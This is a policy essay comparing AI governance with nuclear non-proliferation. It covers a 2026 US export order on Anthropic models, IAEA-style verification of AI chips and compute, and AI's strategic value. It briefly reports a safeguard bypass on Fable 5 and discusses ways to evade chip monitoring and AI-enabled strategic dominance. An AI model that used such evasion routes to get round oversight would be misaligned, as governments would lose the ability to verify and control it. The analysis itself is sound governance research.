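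Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the two share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of approved partners, to find and repair weaknesses in software.

That Friday, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to a Bloomberg report in Business Standard. "Foreign person" covered companies incorporated abroad and anyone who was neither a US citizen nor a lawful US resident, including any such employees at Anthropic.

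Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department immediately impose a licence requirement on one company without first publishing a rule. According to Just Security, the department had often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in Lutnick's letter. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is an export regulation that lets it require licences where a product might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The law firm found no precedent for using those grounds to demand a licence for every foreigner, whatever the country or purpose.

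It was also doubtful whether using a model over the internet is an export. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, distinguishes controls on a model's weights, on dangerous answers and on any access to the running model. The weights fit export law best, but they never leave Anthropic's servers, so controlling them would affect foreign employees but hardly any customers. Answers that helped someone build a cyberweapon might count as controlled technology. Access is the hardest to fit into the law. The department had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that many members thought it had none.

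The department could have replied that giving users access amounts to handing over the technology, because distillation lets them extract the model's knowledge. The Harvard essay doubts this argument would work. Engineers can also, with effort, reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the rules do not treat showing that version to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing partly that the department had exceeded its powers. The government withdrew the order a week later.

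### Two accounts of why

The government's case comes mostly from anonymous officials and from David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser. Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies its computing power, had told the administration that its researchers could bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Sacks said the method made a cyberweapon usable, and that Anthropic refused to fix it or withdraw the model because it "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". According to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, a senior official called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

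Officials also objected to how widely Mythos had been shared, according to *How Anthropic lost the White House’s trust*, a Washington Post report in The Spokesman-Review. They had approved a list of 111 organisations for early access, then learned that about 50 more already had it. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that they suspected of ties to China. Anthropic quickly cut it off. The officials said Anthropic had taken days to name the extra recipients, while a person close to Anthropic denied that it had withheld the telecommunications company's name. The government also suspected that a group linked to China had used Amazon's method, but the evidence for this is unclear, according to Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*. Anthropic said that nobody had raised this suspicion with it and that it blocks access from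 inside China.

Anthropic maintained that the method was narrow. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening, the company said the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that the flaws Fable 5 had found were minor and already known. After two weeks of testing, it added that several weaker models could find the same flaws. In the one case where Fable 5 had shown how to exploit a flaw, every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

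Anthropic was testing its own product and had a great deal of money at stake. But the tests are specific enough for others to repeat, and the government published no evidence of its own. If Anthropic was right, the order withheld little that foreigners could not get elsewhere. Officials may have feared that a better way around the safeguards would give the public the full abilities of Mythos 5. Anthropic itself says that no model's safeguards are likely to be perfect.

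### Shutting out everyone

Within hours of receiving the letter, Anthropic switched off both models for every customer in the world, including Americans, because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Its older models stayed available.

On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Fable 5 remained unavailable. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day. In his letter, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on releases and report malicious activity, according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's method in more than 99% of cases, though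 it also blocked harmless requests more often.

A hosted model is therefore almost completely excludable, if the aim is to exclude everybody. No nuclear supplier could have shut down reactors around the world in one evening, and the United States cannot switch off chips already smuggled into China. Horowitz and Kahn's claim that AI has nothing a government can withhold is too broad in this respect. But the order could not recall the answers people had received in the three days before it, or any model that someone had trained on those answers.

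A non-proliferation regime also has to supply some countries while refusing others, and the order failed at that. Nuclear suppliers can do it because they sell large, fixed equipment and know which country it is going to. An AI company sells to accounts and can't tell a user's citizenship from an account. Often the requests come from software, not directly from a person. National Law Review describes companies that have built models into internal tools and automated systems, which pass on requests from staff and contractors of many nationalities. An American firm could unknowingly break the rule if a foreign colleague used its coding software.

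Banks check their customers' identities, and an AI company with several months to prepare could do the same, though it would lose some customers and the rest would give up some privacy. These checks could not stop an approved user from passing on answers or lending out an account. Blocking users by location is easier, but they can hide their location by routing their traffic through another country.

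Approving named organisations, as the exemption of 26 June and the earlier list of Mythos partners did, worked better than sorting people by nationality. The dispute over the 50 extra recipients shows how quickly such a list can grow, but also that a company can remove a doubtful recipient soon after someone identifies it. Approving each recipient is practical for a hacking tool with a few hundred users, but for a general-purpose model it would mean that officials choose which firms in the economy may have the best software. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 to vetted partners in June, at the government's request, and that Sam Altman objected to "the government picking the customers".

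The order also gave foreign businesses a reason to avoid American models, since they had seen one disappear overnight without explanation. An open-weight model may be some months behind, but no government can shut it off once a company has its own copy. If enough customers choose open-weight models for this reason, repeated cutoffs will reduce the number of foreign users whose access Washington can block.

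Washington has not built a standing system of controls on models since then, though the Commerce Department can still impose controls by sending another letter. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 put the weights of some advanced closed models on the export control list. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the November 2026 rule that tightened controls on rented chips removed that entry.

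## Monitoring inputs: nuclear inspection applied to computing

Even if export controls on chips leak, chips could help governments verify compliance with an AI agreement, because inspectors only need to observe them. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, July 2025) recommends concentrating on chips because they are physical objects, which governments can check more easily than data or algorithms. AI also cannot run without hardware. Many proposals for monitoring chips borrow from the IAEA.

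### How the IAEA checks a country

The IAEA starts from a government's declaration of its nuclear material and must establish that it is correct, meaning the listed material is where the government says it is, and complete, meaning the government has left nothing out. The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary accordingly lists three aims for a country with a comprehensive agreement: to detect the removal of declared material, undeclared production at declared sites, and undeclared material or activities anywhere else.

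A government must tell the agency about a new plant as soon as it decides to build one, and supply the design before any nuclear material arrives. Inspectors compare the building with the plans and choose where to take measurements.

Once the plant is running, they rely mainly on material accounting, which works like checking a bank statement. For each part of the plant, the operator reports the opening stock, what came in, what went out and the closing stock. The inspectors then calculate

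unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

With perfect measurements and no theft, the gap between recorded and measured nuclear material would be zero. It rarely is, because instruments have errors and some material sticks in pipes and filters. Inspectors have to judge whether the gap is larger than ordinary error would explain.

Inspectors can check the operator's figures independently. Uranium and plutonium give off radiation that identifies them, so a portable detector can often confirm what a sealed container holds. Spent fuel glows blue under water, and inspectors can photograph the glow from above the pool. They also send samples to the agency's laboratories near Vienna, where one technique works on as little as a trillionth of a gram.

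Between visits, the agency relies on seals and cameras. A seal shows whether someone has opened a container, but it doesn't keep anyone out. Some seals record every opening electronically, and inspectors can read them remotely. A broken seal doesn't prove theft, so inspectors measure the material again to check whether any is missing.

All of this happens at sites the government has declared. To find undeclared ones, inspectors wipe dust from surfaces and look for particles that don't fit the declaration, such as uranium enriched further than the government has reported. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) lists satellite images and published information as further ways to find hidden facilities. Where the Additional Protocol applies, inspectors can also visit at short notice.

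The "significant quantity" is the amount of missing nuclear material that inspectors try to detect. Besides the amounts for highly enriched uranium and plutonium, the IAEA uses 75 kilograms of uranium-235 for uranium enriched to less than 20%, which a bomb-maker would have to enrich further. The figures include material lost in manufacture, so they exceed the minimum that could sustain a chain reaction.

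How often inspectors need to check depends on how quickly a government could turn the material into bomb parts. The IAEA estimates seven to ten days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal, one to three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium.

The agency offers governments "credible assurances" and says absolute assurance is impossible. For the five recognised nuclear powers, its conclusions for 2024 covered only material in selected facilities, as Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports.

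### Which nuclear tools carry over

Critics usually reject an IAEA for AI by pointing to general differences between AI and nuclear technology. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) examines the agency's methods one at a time, without arguing for or against a new institution. She lists 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate a country and groups them by whether the information comes from the government's own reports, from inspectors, or from other sources such as news reports and other governments. For each tool, she looks for a counterpart in model development and in computing hardware. She then assesses how technically difficult the counterpart would be, whether several countries would have to cooperate, who would be willing to use it, and whether it would take a year or decades.

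Krawec discusses three tools at length. The most promising is the IAEA's database of public information, which searches the web twice a day for news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts about nuclear activity. It labels each item by country and facility, and analysts correct the labels. She rates an AI version as highly feasible because researchers could build one without permission from any government or company. It could gather model releases, patents, research papers and shipping records for chips.

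She gives a medium rating to voluntary reporting. Governments can tell the IAEA more than their agreements require, for example about exports of uranium ore concentrate, or report monthly instead of yearly. AI companies already publish some information about their models' abilities and risks, and could add accident reports or security test results, but only if they agreed to.

The third tool is the inventory that every nuclear plant submits, listing its material by type, quantity, form and location. The AI counterpart would be a confidential list of all the hardware in a data centre. Krawec calls the idea sound but gives it a low rating, because it needs a central body with the power to demand the lists, and no such body exists.

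Krawec's ratings mostly measure how easily someone could start using a tool, not how much it would reveal. The IAEA uses public information to test governments' declarations. Without declarations to test, an AI database would contain only what companies and journalists had chosen to publish. The inventory would reveal the most about chips, but it also depends most on an agreement between governments. Krawec partly allows for this when she recommends comparing several sources of information, as the IAEA does.

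Many of the agency's other tools measure nuclear material, and those have no direct equivalent in AI. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that the nuclear approach therefore loses its basis. Inspectors can count centrifuges and measure enrichment without knowing how to build a bomb, but they need abilities comparable to the developer's to judge what an AI model can do. This argument is strong against a treaty that limits capabilities, but weaker against one that limits hardware or the size of training runs, because inspectors can count chips without understanding the models that run on them.

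### Registering and locating chips

Scher and Thiergart (2024) give the most detailed plan for counting these inputs in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They imagine the United States and China checking each other, and assume that either might spend billions of dollars on cheating but that leaders badly want the agreement to work.

Under their plan, every owner of AI chips would record the chips and their locations in a central register, and update the register after each sale. Inspectors would visit data centres and compare serial numbers with the register. They could check a random sample instead of every chip. If 1% of the registered chips were missing and inspectors looked for 300 chosen at random, they would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one missing. Between visits, cameras and guarded exits would show whether anyone had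 moved chips. American and Soviet negotiators agreed to similar permanent monitoring at some missile factories.

Scher and Thiergart think that governments could set up the register and begin inspections within a year. Krawec gives hardware inventories a low rating because she starts from a different political assumption. She asks what is feasible without an international body, while they assume that governments are willing to create what is needed.

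New chips are easier to track than those already in use, because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones and inspectors could record each chip as it leaves. Millions of chips were already in use when Scher and Thiergart wrote, and nobody had kept a central record of them. Governments would have to rely on owners' reports, sales records, intelligence and informants to find them.

Chips could also report their location. A trusted server sends a chip a message and times the reply, which the chip signs with a secret digital key. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres a millisecond, so if a server in Singapore receives the reply within 10 milliseconds of sending its message, the chip cannot be much more than 1,000 kilometres away. Using several servers in different places narrows the area further. This would show roughly where a chip is without an inspector entering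 the building.

The weak point of location checks is the key stored on the chip, because anyone who extracted it could make another device respond as if it were that chip. Nvidia's H100 has such a key, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that it would withstand a determined government's attempts to extract it. They expect location checks to take two to four years to develop. If the checks required new chips, replacing most of the existing stock would take at least a further year.

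### What a 1% error would hide

Any register would be imperfect, as nuclear accounting is. The reprocessing plant at Rokkasho in northern Japan is designed to extract plutonium from spent fuel. Greenpeace's *New Japanese plutonium plant to increase proliferation risk* (2002) put its potential output at up to 8,000 kilograms a year. A 1% measurement error at such a plant could make its accounts wrong by 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities of 8 kilograms each, even if nothing had been stolen. A real theft of that size could therefore go unnoticed.

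Greenpeace, which campaigns against nuclear power, gives a higher estimate than the industry does. Japan's power companies expected 6.6 tonnes a year at full capacity, according to SRS Watch (2023). At that rate, a 1% error would be 66 kilograms a year, still more than eight significant quantities.

The 1% is an assumption, but Japan has had larger gaps. In January 2003 an official said that a smaller plant at Tokaimura had extracted 6,890 kilograms of plutonium since 1977, 206 kilograms less than the original estimates for the spent fuel (Dawn's *Plutonium ‘missing’ at Japanese N-plant* (2003)). The gap was about 3% of the estimate, or more than 25 significant quantities. The official mainly blamed poor measurements and miscalculation.

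CNIC's *Data*, a report on Japan's plutonium stocks from a Tokyo group critical of nuclear power, adds that yearly accounting gaps too small to cause alarm can total a bomb's worth over several years. The Japanese government replies that seals and surveillance would catch what the accounts miss. That is reasonable, but it implies that accounting alone is not enough at a plant this large.

A comparable calculation for AI might start with a register of 10 million chips. This is a cautious figure. Epoch AI's estimate that 660,000 H100-equivalents in smuggled chips were about 3% of the world's AI computing power implies a total of some 22 million at the end of 2025. A register of 10 million that missed 1% would leave out 100,000 chips. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second each, roughly 40% of an H100's advertised speed, these would perform in 100 days

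100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

That is enough for a frontier-scale training run and nearly 60 times what the example model with 100 billion weights needed. A 1% error therefore looks serious in both fields.

But the two errors have different causes, and inspectors would have to deal with them differently. At Rokkasho, the uncertainty comes from measuring powders and liquids inside a declared plant. Better instruments would reduce it but could not eliminate it. Chips are separate objects with serial numbers, so inspectors can count those in a declared data centre almost exactly. The 100,000 missing chips would be ones that had never entered the register, so checking registered chips would not reveal them, however large the sample. Given the scale of chip smuggling, the error in a new register may also be more than 1%.

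The same arithmetic gives a rough "significant quantity" for chips, the amount governments would have to look for to prevent an undeclared training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. It would be about 29,000 chips if the cheat had 100 days, or 8,000 if it had a year. The register would have to be accurate to about 0.3% in the first case and 0.08% in the second. Both numbers of chips would shrink every year as algorithms improved.

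### Looking for undeclared data centres

A country can hide plutonium in a vault, but hidden chips are useful only while they are running, which takes a great deal of electricity and cooling. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment, 100,000 of them would draw 140 megawatts. Satellites can photograph the construction of a site that size and its power lines, and intelligence agencies can analyse electricity grids. Krawec suggests research on whether radar and heat images could show how much energy a data centre uses.

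These methods are available now, but Scher and Thiergart don't want to rely on them. From above, an AI data centre looks much like one that stores photographs or processes payments, and may be hard to tell from other industrial buildings. They think searching for data centres may work for sites with more than 50,000 chips, which would draw about 70 megawatts on the same assumption. But a site with 5,000 chips would draw only 7 megawatts, and methods for training one model across several sites are improving. An undeclared project could therefore be spread across ordinary-looking buildings that attract little attention.

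They therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory and using the search for data centres as a second check. Nuclear inspectors can detect past work at a site from a few particles of enriched uranium, but nobody has found a comparable trace that a training run leaves in a building.

### Checking what the chips compute

To verify a treaty that limits training runs, inspectors need to know whether a chip is running a chatbot or training a prohibited model. They can't determine this from the chip's location alone.

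Scher and Thiergart propose that data centres keep a log of every job, as part of what they call compute accounting. An operator would need to show only that the unexplained chip time is too little for a violation, rather than what every chip did every hour. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips and the limit is 10²⁶ FLOP. In 30 days it could perform about 1.04 × 10²⁶ FLOP, just over the limit. If the operator shows that 95% of the chip time went on permitted work, the remaining 5% is about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, far below the limit. But if the same share stayed unexplained every month, it would add up to enough for a prohibited run in under 20 months. The IAEA has the same problem with slow thefts of nuclear material, which it calls "protracted diversion".

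Inspectors could check the log by rerunning a random sample of jobs in a data centre that both governments trust. The operator would save enough information about each job to reproduce it. If 5% of the log entries were false, and a rerun always exposed a false one, 60 random checks would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. The data centre could show inspectors only whether each result matched, not the code or the weights.

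A government would still have to send its most valuable software to that building. Scher and Thiergart compare the sensitivity of such information to that of the location of nuclear weapons. Each side would also have to be sure that the other had not tampered with the equipment, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

Inspectors could instead watch the chips from outside, for example by measuring how much power they use. Training and running a model can produce different patterns, but a well-funded government could afford to disguise one as the other. This would be harder if inspectors were first allowed to see the code while they recorded what normal use looks like.

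Limits on the connections between chips are more promising, because inspectors could enforce them without seeing any code. Chips that train a model together must keep exchanging corrections to its weights. For the 100-billion-weight example model, one full exchange is 200 gigabytes, while sending answers to users takes only about four bytes per token.

If a data centre put its chips into groups of 128 and limited each group to sending out one megabyte a second, each group could still send about 250,000 tokens of text a second. But a full exchange of training updates between groups would take more than two days, and ten thousand exchanges would take over 60 years. A single group would also need about 60 years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP on its own. Inspectors could check the cables and watch them with cameras.

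But developers may find ways to train with fewer or smaller exchanges, so the limit might have to become stricter over time. The limit would also obstruct legitimate services that send large files, such as video generation.

In the longer term, a small secure processor could sit beside each AI chip, inside a case that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. The processor could record what the chip does or restrict which other chips it works with. Scher and Thiergart estimate one to two years for development, then about another year to manufacture the devices and fit them to existing chips. Governments would have to find those chips before fitting the devices.

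### People inside the companies

Counting chips doesn't show whether a developer ran the safety tests it promised, or whether the model it tested is the one it released. Someone has to examine the model, and probably talk to the staff. Auditors could do this inside the company, much as IAEA inspectors work inside nuclear plants.

Certain Nvidia chips would help auditors because they can run a program in a sealed part of the processor that hides the data even from the machine's owner. An auditor could test the developer's model there without getting its weights or revealing the questions to the developer. The sealed area could also confirm that the tested weights are the same as those in the model the company offers to customers. Scher and Thiergart expected basic versions of this soon but doubted that existing chips could resist an attack by a government. They also pointed out that tests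 of AI models are immature, so an honest test of the right model may still fail to show whether it is dangerous.

Interviews and protection for whistleblowers need no new technology, and insiders have sometimes revealed what inspectors missed. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts that the Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons after signing the treaty against them, until defectors exposed the programme. That treaty did not provide for inspectors. Iran's nuclear programme was subject to inspection, but the same paper reports that an Iranian opposition group exposed it in 2002 and that inspectors from the IAEA then confirmed violations. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* instead credits the IAEA with uncovering Iran's undeclared facilities.

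A secret AI project would be hard to hide from its own staff, who could report it. Scher and Thiergart estimate that only hundreds to thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI or advanced chipmaking, so governments could also notice if many of them disappeared into secret work. But whistleblowers take a much greater risk in an authoritarian country than in California, so relying on them would work better against some governments than others.

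### What could work now

Scher and Thiergart made these estimates in November 2024, and their timings depend on governments paying for the work.

| Check | Time to make it ready | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chips and owners | Less than a year | Millions of chips that nobody has tracked |
| Counting chips in data centres, with cameras | Less than a year | Governments have to let inspectors in |
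| Inspecting chip factories | Less than a year | The same |
| Satellite search for data centres | Less than a year | AI sites look like other buildings |
| Location reports from chips | Two to four years | Protecting each chip's secret key |
| Seals and other signs of tampering on chips | One to five years | Some versions require new chips |

The checks that are nearly ready can show where chips are, but not what they are computing. Harack and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about whole agreements. They judge that governments could already verify a project in which they pool resources, but not rules about what data centres compute. They expect that governments could verify such rules after five years of serious effort. This would require monitoring devices in the data centres and a jointly checked facility for confidential computations. They say "maybe" about detecting AI emergencies,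 and expect checks on AI-enabled weapons to remain limited even after five years, partly because armed forces will not open such systems to rivals.

Their forecast is fairly robust because they assume many unfavourable conditions: developers can spread training over many sites, methods improve quickly, armed forces use AI for secret work, and a treaty covers even those uses. However, Scher contributed to both the forecast and the earlier study, so the two are not fully independent. Nobody has tested the complete system against a government that was trying to cheat.

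Lack of technology does not rule out an early agreement. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often replace devices that don't exist yet, so governments that trusted each other less could use more inspectors. But access also exposes secrets, especially where civilian and military AI are hard to tell apart. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), Akash Wasil and three colleagues sort ten checks by the access they need. Governments can use some with little or no help from the country they suspect, while others need its permission or special rules for hardware. The checks that reveal the most about a training run generally need the most cooperation.

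### When inspectors find a violation

Even very good inspections would only tell governments that someone had broken the agreement. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) uses Iran, Syria and Russia to show how uncertain the next step is.

After inspectors confirmed Iran's violations, the Security Council imposed sanctions. In 2015, Iran agreed to limit its nuclear work and accept extensive inspections in return for sanctions relief. The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions. IAEA reports showed that Iran kept complying at first, but it then began to break the limits. Although verification had worked, the deal failed because the United States changed its policy.

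Syria's case involved the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the inspectorate for the chemical weapons treaty. Its members can demand an inspection of another member at 12 hours' notice, and that member has no right to refuse. In 2021 they suspended some of Syria's rights after inspectors found that it had used chemical weapons. Stronger measures needed approval from the Security Council, where Russia supported Syria and could veto them.

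In 2024 the United States concluded that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine. It imposed sanctions, but Wasil notes that the OPCW had not opened an official investigation. Wasil and colleagues also cite New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. Russia stopped American inspections under the treaty in 2022 and suspended its participation the following year. Both governments said they would keep to the limits, but neither could send inspectors to confirm that the other was doing so.

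An AI agreement would face the same difficulty, because the countries with the most chips include permanent members of the Security Council. Enforcers would also have less time to act. Four years passed between the exposure of Iran's programme and its referral to the Council in 2006. In that time, a developer with enough chips could finish fourteen 100-day training runs, and it could copy the weights elsewhere as soon as the first run ended.

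Governments could respond faster by refusing to sell the violator more chips, but *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that an AI agency would depend on governments to act. The violator would also keep the chips it already had.

The secure processors that Scher and Thiergart describe could make enforcement more direct. A chip might work only while it had a current licence, which an international regulator would renew if inspections had gone well. If a government expelled the inspectors, its chips would stop working when their licences ran out, without a Security Council vote. Nuclear inspectors have no equivalent, since centrifuges can keep running after they leave. But a government would have to give others the power to shut down computers that its economy and perhaps its army depended on. It would also have strong reasons to disable the licence check or build chips without one.

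Wasil does not expect any agreement to last indefinitely, but he argues that one could still be worth having if it gave researchers enough time to learn how to build very powerful AI safely, which might take 10, 30 or 50 years. The Iran deal was a partial success by that standard, since it restricted Iran's programme and gave inspectors extensive access while the parties observed it. But its limits began to fail within a few years, much less than the 10 years in Wasil's shortest estimate.

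## Whether AI's strategic value is continuous or binary

The benefit of delaying a technology's spread by a few years depends on the strategic value a country gains by having it sooner. Horowitz and Kahn's third objection to the nuclear model, in their AI Frontiers essay, is that the strategic value of a nuclear weapon is binary, while that of AI is continuous, like that of aircraft carriers, machine guns and electricity.

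### A step and a slope

Suppose c measures how capable a country's technology is, and V is what that technology is worth to the country each year. If the value is binary, V is zero until c reaches some threshold and a large amount B from then on. If the value is continuous, V rises by s for each unit of c. If only the advantage over a rival counts, V is s times the difference between the two countries' capabilities, so it shrinks as the rival catches up.

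Keeping a country below the step for d years denies it B × d. On the slope, if c grows by g units a year, a country d years behind lacks g × d units. The delay is therefore worth s × g × d, the yearly rise in value times the length of the delay.

Suppose a bomb is worth 100 a year to its owner and each year's progress in AI adds 10 to AI's annual value, in arbitrary units. A country whose bomb is delayed by five years loses 500. A country kept four months behind in AI loses about 3.3 a year, so it would take 150 years to lose as much. But continuity alone doesn't determine how much a lag matters, because continuous value can still rise steeply. If a year's progress in AI added 300, a country four months behind would lose as much each year as it would by not having the bomb.

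### Old bombs and old models

Old nuclear weapons and old AI models illustrate the contrast. According to *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, a chapter by the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann, a 15-kiloton bomb like the one that destroyed Hiroshima would kill an estimated 83,800 people if it exploded above Houston. The largest bomb in the American arsenal is 80 times as powerful but would kill about 356,000, or roughly four times as many. Either prospect would make most governments hesitate to attack, so a country with a 1945 design still has most of the strategic value a bomb can provide.

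GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, has kept much less of its value. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* scores it at 125.8 on the Capabilities Index, while Epoch's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) scores OpenAI's September 2026 model at 167. Anyone can now download a better model than GPT-4, so having GPT-4 gives a country no advantage.

Epoch estimates that the best score has recently risen by 14 to 15 points a year. At that rate, a four-month lag, about what Epoch found for open-weight models, equals roughly 5 points, or an eighth of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra. This conversion is approximate, since scores jump when new models are released and Epoch measured the gap directly at 8 points.

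However, a steady rise on the index doesn't prove that strategic value rises steadily. A gain of 5 points might matter a great deal for breaking into computers but hardly at all for translating letters. The military value of uranium rises unevenly, even though enrichment increases smoothly from 0.7% to 90%. Horowitz and Kahn's argument depends on AI having no comparable point at which a little more capability suddenly changes what its owner can do.

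### How binary the bomb is

The value of nuclear weapons is less binary than Horowitz and Kahn suggest. In a talk at UCLA, Fuhrmann pointed out that in almost every year of the nuclear age, far more states had the technology to make a bomb, a capacity scholars call nuclear latency, than had made one. In *Influence Without Arms*, Fuhrmann (2024) finds that latency strengthens deterrence and brings wider influence, so a state can gain some of the value without having a bomb. He also finds that latency triggers conflict and arms races. His statistical chapter, *Reaping Rewards*, looks at what happens to military disputes, crises, foreign-policy preferences and American troop deployments once a country acquires latency.

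Fuhrmann describes three ways a country can deter an enemy with a nuclear bomb it hasn't built. One is to threaten to build a bomb if provoked. In 1977 a Yugoslav general, Ivan Kukoč, announced that his country would do so if attacked, and Yugoslavia had the reactors and a small reprocessing plant to make this plausible. Another is to count on finishing a bomb during a long war. American military intelligence judged in 1999 that Japan could make a crude device within a year, so an enemy that started a war with Japan might face a nuclear attack before the war ended.

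The third way is to leave the enemy unsure whether the bomb already exists. Before the ground war against Iraq in 1991, the American commander, Norman Schwarzkopf, worried that Saddam Hussein might have a nuclear device to use on coalition troops. The coalition still attacked in February. Saddam had started a crash programme after invading Kuwait and hoped to have his first weapon by April.

Latency is worth less than an arsenal. As *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* explains, a threat to build a bomb is more believable than a threat to use one, but less frightening. The threat must also come with a believable promise to stay unarmed if others hold back. Iran's large stock of uranium enriched to 60% did not protect its nuclear sites from bombing in 2025, and may have helped provoke it.

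A first bomb may not be enough either. In the RAND and Perry World House volume by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that North Korea, with 7% of the population of the United States and a minuscule economy, is quite secure against invasion because of its nuclear forces, provided that enough of them would survive an attack to strike back. A country with one or two bombs in a known location doesn't have that security, because an enemy might destroy them first. The steep part of the curve therefore comes somewhat later than Horowitz and Kahn put it, when a country has a force that can survive an attack.

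Beyond that point, Fearon argues, the number of warheads matters much less. Thousands of extra warheads have not enabled the United States to overthrow the North Korean government or stop it from building weapons. He compares war before nuclear weapons to wrestling, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares a nuclear crisis to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk, so a weak country that cares more about the outcome can outbid a strong one.

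But the nuclear powers have acted as if extra weapons had value. *Just Like Yesterday?* (2023) reviews four books that challenge the theory that mutual deterrence reduces the pressure to compete, and try to explain why states pursue expansive nuclear policies. The usefulness of nuclear weapons also varies by purpose. According to the Cato Institute's *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy*, Fuhrmann and Todd Sechser found that nuclear-armed states have no more leverage in territorial disputes than other states, although their weapons are extremely useful for deterrence.

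The value of a nuclear programme therefore starts to rise before a country has a bomb, climbs steeply as the country acquires a survivable force, and may keep rising slowly afterwards. Horowitz and Kahn's contrast with AI still holds, because the steep rise is large and an old bomb keeps its value. But the non-proliferation regime has worked even though the value does not arrive all at once. It lets Japan have reactors and plutonium under inspection, although these give Japan some of the influence of a nuclear power, and forbids the weapon. A treaty on AI would likewise not need strategic value to jump at a single point, though it would need value to rise steeply enough over some range of capability to make a limit there worth enforcing.

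### When a lead becomes decisive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the most extreme such stretch in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He said a project has a "decisive strategic advantage" if its technology and other strengths would let it dominate the whole world. He argued that the leading project's chance of getting one depends on how its lead compares with the time AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A project a few months ahead would finish this transition before its rivals started if it took weeks, but would go through it alongside them if it took decades.

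Horowitz and Kahn accept that superintelligence, unlike other AI, might have binary strategic value. They add in AI Frontiers that advanced AI is already valuable before anyone reaches superintelligence, so acquiring AI would still differ in kind from acquiring a bomb. On this view, AI's strategic value might rise gradually and then jump. That is a large concession, because a government that expects the jump has reason to worry about small differences in AI capability before it happens.

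*Superintelligence Strategy* describes how AI's strategic value could jump through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all of the research that produces their successors. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang imagine one AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, then 10,000 copies of it working around the clock. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, they observe, a decade of AI development would fit into a year.

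A tenfold speed-up would make a short lead more valuable. The Capabilities Index would rise by 140 to 150 points a year, if it were still meaningful at that level, and a four-month lead would amount to nearly 50 points instead of 5. A rival using the same methods would still be only four months behind, but during those months it would face an opponent with a larger advantage than the 41 points between GPT-4, the best model of early 2023, and GPT-6 Astra, today's best.

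Whether such a lead would be decisive depends on what the leader could do with it before the rival caught up. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang distinguish two levels of advantage. At the lower level, a state could overpower others, for example by suddenly disabling their power grids and communications, but could not escape nuclear retaliation. At the higher level, which they call a strategic monopoly, it could also neutralise its rivals' nuclear weapons. They suggest that AI might do this by locating submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by making missile defence work.

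Fearon thinks a strategic monopoly is very unlikely. To cancel nuclear deterrence, a state would need either a first strike that destroyed practically all of an enemy's weapons or a nearly perfect defence. A first strike would require thousands of uncertain steps to go right the first time, since nobody could rehearse it. The enemy could make it harder by using decoys, moving weapons randomly so that no intelligence could predict their location, and putting submarines in inland lakes such as Baikal, where those hunting them cannot follow. Even if missile defence became very good, a nuclear power could smuggle bombs into the other country.

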